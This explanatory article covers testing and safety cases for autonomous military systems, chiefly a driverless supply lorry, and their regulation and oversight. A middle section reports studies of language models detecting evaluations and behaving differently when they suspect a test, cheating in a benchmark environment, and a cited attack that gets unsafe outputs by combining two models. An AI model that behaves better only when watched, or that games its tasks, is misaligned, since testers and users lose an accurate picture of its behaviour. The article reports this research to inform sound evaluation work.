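A test with two driverless lorries can miss a problem that appears in a longer convoy. Suppose each lorry slows by 1.2 times as much as the one in front. If the leader slows by 2 metres per second, the first follower slows by 2.4, which is not alarming. But the tenth follower slows by 2 × 1.2¹⁰, or 12.4 metres per second. At a normal speed of 15 metres per second, it almost stops, and any traffic behind has to brake hard. George Gunter and colleagues studied the adaptive cruise control in seven car models from 2018 and found that all seven also amplified changes of speed along a line of vehicles.

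Combinations of AI models can also lose safety properties that each model has alone. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, in which an attacker used two models to produce unsafe outputs. The attack succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone, but 43 per cent of the time with both. Two independent chances would have raised the rate to no more than about 6 per cent, so most of the increase came from combining the models. Because the attack was deliberate, the experiment does not show how often a team of agents would fail by accident, but it does show that testers cannot add up the safety results for separate models to get a result for the team.

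The remedy is to test the whole system. Testers can run the complete team on realistic tasks, change how its members connect, and plant an error, such as a wrong position in one agent's message, to see which other agents notice it, pass it on or act on it. Richard and colleagues recommend reopening the safety assessment whenever an agent joins or leaves, even if the new agent has passed its own tests.

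The number of runs such tests require grows quickly as agents are added. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, before testers vary the order of messages or the task. The results are also noisy. In one review that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent methods for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between identical runs. A developer might therefore reorganise a team of agents, see a better score, and have no good evidence that the new arrangement helped.

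### Recognising a test

Some systems behave differently in tests because they detect that they are being tested. The best-known conventional example is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars contained software that detected an official emissions test from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

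Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to recognise emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests from its training without anyone intending it. To measure this ability, researchers show a model records of tests and of real use and ask which is which. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

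In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer records and got scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the records and questions differ, but within each of the three commercial families in the newer test, the latest model scored highest. The researchers asked the models directly, so these figures are closer to a maximum than to a measure of everyday behaviour. The style of the model that wrote the real conversations also affected the scores.

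Testers can't rely on a model's output to show that it has detected a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internal states researchers can inspect. In all six, a simple measurement of those states separated tests from real conversations better than chance, with a score above 0.7. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had detected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs did. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) similarly found that 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5 per cent of their written reasoning under every condition.

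### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may still behave normally. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested.

Other experiments found larger effects. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers. The bias fell greatly in almost every model when the prompt included a note that it was part of an evaluation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice put Anthropic's models in an environment that offered an obvious way to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs,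 but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work with one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from letting it infer this. The note in *Value Leakage* had a large effect, which suggests that the models were not already behaving as if they were under test. If they had been, the note would have changed little.

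Researchers can study a model's unprompted recognition that it is being tested by suppressing the internal signal for it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour in that model, particularly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, even in real use, in which case the suppression also removed a safeguard.

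Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5.2, seems to act more often than Opus 5.5 on a suspicion that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's analysis linked recognising a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit records, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

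Suppose a model cheats in 34 per cent of runs when it does not suspect a test and 7 per cent when it does. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and wrongly suspects 10 per cent of real tasks, testers will measure a cheating rate of 12.4 per cent, while users will experience 31.3 per cent. If suspecting a test had no effect on cheating, the two rates would be the same however good the model was at spotting tests. Testers therefore need to measure both how well the model recognises tests and how much suspecting one changes its behaviour.

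### Making tests look real

The emissions researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring cars in ordinary use, and testers of AI models are trying something similar. They can take real conversations, remove the last answer and have the new model write another, so that most of the material is genuine. But Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style affected the results even when they replaced as many as nine messages. Real conversations also raise privacy questions and contain few of the rare, dangerous situations that testers most want to examine.

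Hiding the test from a system is not always enough, because a learned component can depend on features of the test range without detecting the test. For example, a vehicle that stops for bright vests rather than for people will perform well on a range where all the staff wear them, but may not stop for a pedestrian without one. Testers can expose this dependence by varying such features, but they can vary only the ones they think of.

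Testers could also plant checks in an agent's ordinary work, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to test screeners, so that the agent could never be sure whether a task was real or a test. Because the checks would have to look like real orders, people and other agents might act on them. If testers sent a false order to move a fuel convoy, for example, someone further along the chain would have to know about the test and be able to stop the lorries before they left.

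## How does the evidence add up to a decision to field?

By the end of a test programme, an army may have braking measurements, detector scores, simulated encounters, a hazard analysis and records of how operators handled planted errors. There is no formula for deciding from these results whether the supply vehicle may drive to a village on its own, but engineers can write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, they usually call it a safety case.

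### A small case for the supply vehicle

Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into three parts. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable, and the evidence is what testers have observed in trials. The argument is the reasoning for why those observations support a claim about the system in use.

Suppose the army wants to use the vehicle on one 12-kilometre gravel road between a depot and a village, at no more than 30 kilometres an hour, in daylight and dry weather. The claim is that, under these conditions, the vehicle will hit fewer than one in a million of the people who cross in front of it. With 20 crossings a day, that is less than one collision every 137 years on average.

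| Supporting claim | Evidence | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle drives only in the stated conditions | It refused to start in all 300 attempts in rain, after dark or off the route | It checks light, rain and position as well on the road as in the trials |
| The camera software detects people in time | It missed nobody in 3,000 recorded crossings on this road | The recordings represent the people it will meet |
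| A separate radar stops the vehicle if the camera software misses someone | It stopped for a dummy in all 3,000 track trials with the camera software switched off | The radar and the camera software do not miss people for the same reason |
| The brakes stop the vehicle in time | The longest of 200 stops on gravel, fully loaded, was 14 metres | People are visible from farther away than that |

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If the camera software and the radar each pass such a test, and they fail independently, testers can be at least 90 per cent confident that the chance of both missing the same person is below about 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Supporting the same figure with crossings alone would have taken about three million crossings.

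A reviewer then points out that traders set up stalls along the verge every Thursday. The stalls hide people from both the camera and the radar, and someone who steps out 5 metres ahead is far inside the vehicle's stopping distance. The testers made no recordings on market days, so they can't assume that even the camera software's one-in-1,000 miss rate holds then. New recordings might give them a rate for market days, but they still could not multiply it by the radar's, because both sensors would miss the same people.

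Every entry in the evidence column is still true, but because of the objection, the evidence no longer justifies the claim. Specialists call such an objection a defeater. The army could exclude market days from the claim or make the vehicle slow down near anything that might hide a person. To stop within 5 metres on gravel, the vehicle would have to slow to about 17 kilometres an hour as it passed the stalls. Engineers would then need evidence that the vehicle recognises stalls and slows down for them.

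### Why officials want an argument

Tate and Sparrow (2018) explain in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* why passing a list of tests is not enough. Most military requirements describe something a system must do, which testers can demonstrate. For example, a marksman shows that a rifle can hit a target at 400 metres by hitting it. The rifle's safety certificate covers a few dangers, such as an explosion in the user's face, but not shooting at friendly troops, because the army relies on selecting and training soldiers to prevent that.

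Engineers have to design an autonomous weapon to prevent such outcomes, but no number of trials can prove that they will never happen, so officials settle for reasonable confidence. Tate and Sparrow add that military risk assessments usually concentrate on known dangers with a probability of around 5 per cent or more. The developers of an autonomous system have to persuade people outside the programme that catastrophes nobody has identified are extremely rare.

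The American company Aurora used a safety case when it began driverless lorry deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. The lorries drove only by day and in good weather at first, and Aurora added night driving that summer. Within weeks of the launch, the lorries' manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for a person in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, though it maintained that safety did not require one.

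An assurance case also lets engineers combine methods that are inadequate on their own, such as a formal proof about the braking controller and track trials of the sensors that supply its data. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends writing the case during development, when engineers can still change a design if they find a claim with no evidence behind it. It also warns that large cases take a lot of time, become hard to manage, and leave people unsure how much overall confidence to have. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed ways to calculate that confidence and found that each could produce implausible results.

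### A safety case for an unsafe aircraft

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The contractor BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger behind the fire, that fuel could reach a hot air duct. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

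Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this mistake because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She prefers that they try to show it is unsafe.

The layout can also distract from weak reasoning. The table for the supply vehicle has an entry in every cell, and a busy official could check each one without asking what might hide a person from both sensors. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues examined three real safety cases and found faulty reasoning in all three.

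Independent review is the usual remedy, but its value depends on what the reviewers do. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, endorsed the contractor's work without having read its reports. A more demanding approach is eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Engineers write down the reasons to doubt each claim, each piece of evidence and each inference, then look for evidence that removes each doubt. Any remaining doubts stay in the case, where the official who approves the system can see them. This makes known objections harder to ignore, but engineers can still miss problems they haven't thought of.

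There is little evidence that assurance cases lead to better decisions. In 2017 David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources for NASA and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits, but the evidence for them was largely experience and professional judgement, with few controlled comparisons. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Safety later improved, but other reforms came at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much safety cases contributed. Researchers could run a more direct test by planting flaws in realistic cases and counting how many reviewers find them, with and without a list of explicit doubts.

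The case for using them therefore rests mostly on principle. An official who approves a system has to infer its future behaviour from limited trials anyway, and writing that inference down gives critics something specific to challenge.

### Who has to be persuaded?

In the US military, the strictest review applies to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some defensive systems that people supervise, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive does not cover unarmed platforms, the supply vehicle would not need this review, even though it could kill someone.

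The directive requires realistic testing of the weapons it covers and new tests after significant changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also lists requirements for training and doctrine that explain to operators and commanders what the autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and for controls that trained operators can easily understand.

The directive was under revision in 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June told the defence secretary to update it within 90 days, by early September, and review it every year afterwards. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the secretary in a letter how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. Gallego (2026) was concerned that any rapid change could endanger American and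 allied forces.

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), also covers unarmed systems. It requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The data must resemble real operations and include conditions absent from the training data. Test organisations must also seek contract terms that give them access to the training data, the models and the training methods. Each programme needs a plan for monitoring the system in service, with criteria that trigger new tests. But the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, so it would not cover a vehicle whose planner had learned to drive by trial and error.

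The department's 2025 guidebooks give the most detailed advice and recommend writing an assurance case, but a programme can decline to follow them.

Road-vehicle rules rely more directly on safety cases. UL 4600, an American standard now in its third edition (2023), requires a full safety case and an independent assessment of it. A company has to justify its own evidence and can update the case with measurements from the road. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. It is voluntary, and the assessor checks the argument without taking responsibility for the decision to launch.

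Under the United Nations system of vehicle regulations, a government authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. The first UN rule for automated driving, in force since 2021, covers lane-keeping on motorways. Negotiators agreed on a much broader draft in January 2026 and put it forward for a vote in June. If it passes, it could take effect in early 2027. Under the draft, authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety, assess its safety case, and check its claims with track and road tests. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles and report what it finds.

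Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Nobody has crash statistics for such drivers alone, so companies will need both a crash rate and an argument that their vehicles meet this standard. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to put the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

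Aviation has the longest experience of approving systems before they have a service record. A regulator has to accept the manufacturer's evidence before an airliner carries passengers. Catastrophic failures have to be too rare to measure, so engineers base their case for safety on the design, the failure rates of parts and the quality of the development process. For learned components, the European rules and the industry standard for the development process are still unfinished.

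Regulatory approval is only as good as the regulator's information. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's original safety assessment assumed the software could move the horizontal tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. The company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but important safety officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

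An airliner's manufacturer has to persuade an outside regulator, but a company that follows UL 4600 may only have to persuade an assessor it hired. In the US military, the buyer, the testers and the users all work for the same department, so the testers' independence matters more.

### Approving a little at a time

Officials can approve a system for a narrow use, collect evidence from that use, and then decide whether to allow more. American regulators did this with twin-engine airliners over oceans. Their rules had long kept such aircraft within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. From 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration allowed two hours for aircraft and airlines with a good record, and from 1988 it allowed three.

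The three-hour limit required a rate of about 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 50,000 hours. A fleet could support that rate by flying 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. Fifty aircraft, each flying ten hours a day on two engines, would accumulate those hours in 150 days. The approach worked because an airliner can usually land safely on one engine, so officials could measure shutdowns instead of waiting for crashes. The argument still assumed that the second engine would not fail for the same reason as the first.

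An army could treat takeovers by the supply vehicle's fallback in the same way. It might first allow journeys with a safety driver aboard, then without one on the depot road, and finally on other roads. It would tighten the limit on takeovers at each stage. As with the engines, this would work only if takeovers came before most accidents. When neither sensor detects a person, the vehicle can hit them without a takeover happening first.

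Richard and colleagues also want approvals to expire. They describe the decision to field a changing system as ongoing, because some of the evidence can come only from service. Each remaining uncertainty would have a named owner and a condition that ends the approval. They draw on practice elsewhere. Nuclear power stations typically go through a periodic safety review every ten years. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a limited range of future changes to a medical device in advance, so its manufacturer does not need a new decision for each one. Britain's new permits for automated passenger services last no more than five years.

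The supply vehicle's approval might end after six months, after any change to its software, or when takeovers exceed an agreed rate. Six months without hitting anyone would be weak evidence for renewal. If the vehicle made 600 journeys in that time, the upper bound on its collision rate would still be one in 200 journeys. Whoever renews the approval therefore has to review the argument again, including whether people have started to use the road differently.

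Nobody yet knows where to set such limits for software agents. Richard and colleagues list this as an open problem because a sensitive limit would interrupt useful systems and a loose one would let their behaviour drift. An approval can also expire in the middle of a battle, when a commander will want to ignore the rule. It may therefore be better to return the vehicle to an earlier stage, with a safety driver, than to ban it.

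### The people and tools behind the rules

These rules create a lot of work for the US military. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that the Department of Defense had counted 378 uses of AI by February. Responsible AI is the department's name for its approach to making them safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services and two intelligence agencies, about one use of AI each.

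EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that seven of ten respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, while the other three did not know whether it would happen. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four reported that none of the system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles. However, all ten had taken at least one step to set up governance, and nine had established or begun to establish oversight bodies.

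The sample is too small and selective to represent all 378 uses. Respondents answered in the summer of 2025, when some of the systems may have been at an early stage. The survey asked about policies and plans, so it cannot show how well anyone tested the systems. It does show that, several months after the manual began to require monitoring plans from the programmes it covers, some offices could not answer a basic question about what happens after deployment.

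According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that it could not use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force reported that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. An official cannot check an argument about training data without knowing what the data were.

According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, the central office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The office mainly sets policy and leaves the services to carry it out, so its three staff did not have to examine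 378 systems themselves. They were still too few to finish the policy work, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan remained incomplete in April 2026.

The Pentagon also reduced its independent test office. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get reports on new weapons from someone outside the programmes buying them. The armed services run the trials, and the director's office approves the plans for major programmes and reports on the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He cited duplicated work and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office had issued the manual on autonomous systems less than six months earlier.

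The cut left the office with half as many people to challenge a test plan or a weak conclusion, at a time when the systems are becoming harder to judge. The services still run their own tests, and some of the office's work may have been redundant.

Better tools could make up for some of the missing staff. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, recommends that the department give testers and contractors shared, validated simulators so that programmes don't have to build their own. It also recommends that testers share case studies, because they lack the accumulated experience with autonomous systems that they have with crewed aircraft. Contracts, it adds, should require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers may otherwise not realise that the system contains a learned component.

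The department has been slow to build such experience. GAO found that four agencies, including the department, were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases, such as those about data rights and testing requirements, because their policies did not require it. GAO had separately recommended a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. Until it identifies that workforce, the department cannot easily tell how many qualified testers it has.

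### How long should soldiers wait?

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth argued that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfect alignment, meaning that a system may not do quite what people intended. Adversaries are investing heavily in military AI, and an army that spends two years testing a drone may field it against an enemy who has since changed tactics. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the department's counter-drone task force made the same point about its weapons, saying that the threat was changing quickly and the task force would not put up with slow bureaucracy.

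The strategy called for the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. The board cannot waive the law that keeps major weapon programmes from going beyond low-rate production before operational testing is complete. Small drones and software often fall outside that law, so their testing depends much more on rules that the board can waive.

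In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the department has not expanded its ability to evaluate models at the same pace. In May it raised the number of companies authorised to supply models for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. The presidential memorandum of June made assurance one of its four main aims, but named no office to carry it out and directed no money to it.

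They also argue that hurried evaluation can slow adoption. Operators who do not know when a model fails may come to distrust it and work around it. The department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, which suggests that testing rules were not the only thing delaying those projects.

Some changes would save time without weakening the evidence. CNAS recommends revising test safety rules because a crash of an uncrewed aircraft may destroy an expensive machine without endangering a pilot. Shared simulators and early agreements on data access would also shorten tests. But these changes need people and money at the start, and a programme with a 30-day deadline has little time to arrange either.

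When more testing delays fielding, the delay can lead to deaths and injuries. A 2009 US Army study found about one casualty, killed or wounded, for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan in 2007. If driverless lorries could replace the crews, a test season in which 48 convoys still ran with crews would lead to about two avoidable casualties at the 2007 rate.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the software has a hidden fault that would injure 40 people before anyone corrected it. If the extra tests have a 50 per cent chance of finding such a fault, they will prevent 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 injuries on average, the same number expected from waiting. If the chance of a fault were 30 per cent, the tests would prevent six injuries on average. If the chance of a fault were 10 per cent and the tests had only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, they would prevent 0.4 injuries on average, and the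 army would do better to field the lorries or design better tests.

Much of the argument over whether to field sooner or test longer is about these probabilities. People also disagree about whose safety counts, because delay mainly endangers soldiers, while a fault in the lorries could mainly endanger villagers. The developer wants to sell the lorries and the programme manager has a deadline, so both have reasons to underestimate the chance of a hidden fault. An independent tester may err towards caution, since people will blame her for an accident more readily than for a delay. The official who decides needs estimates from both sides, and enough of the evidence to see why they differ.
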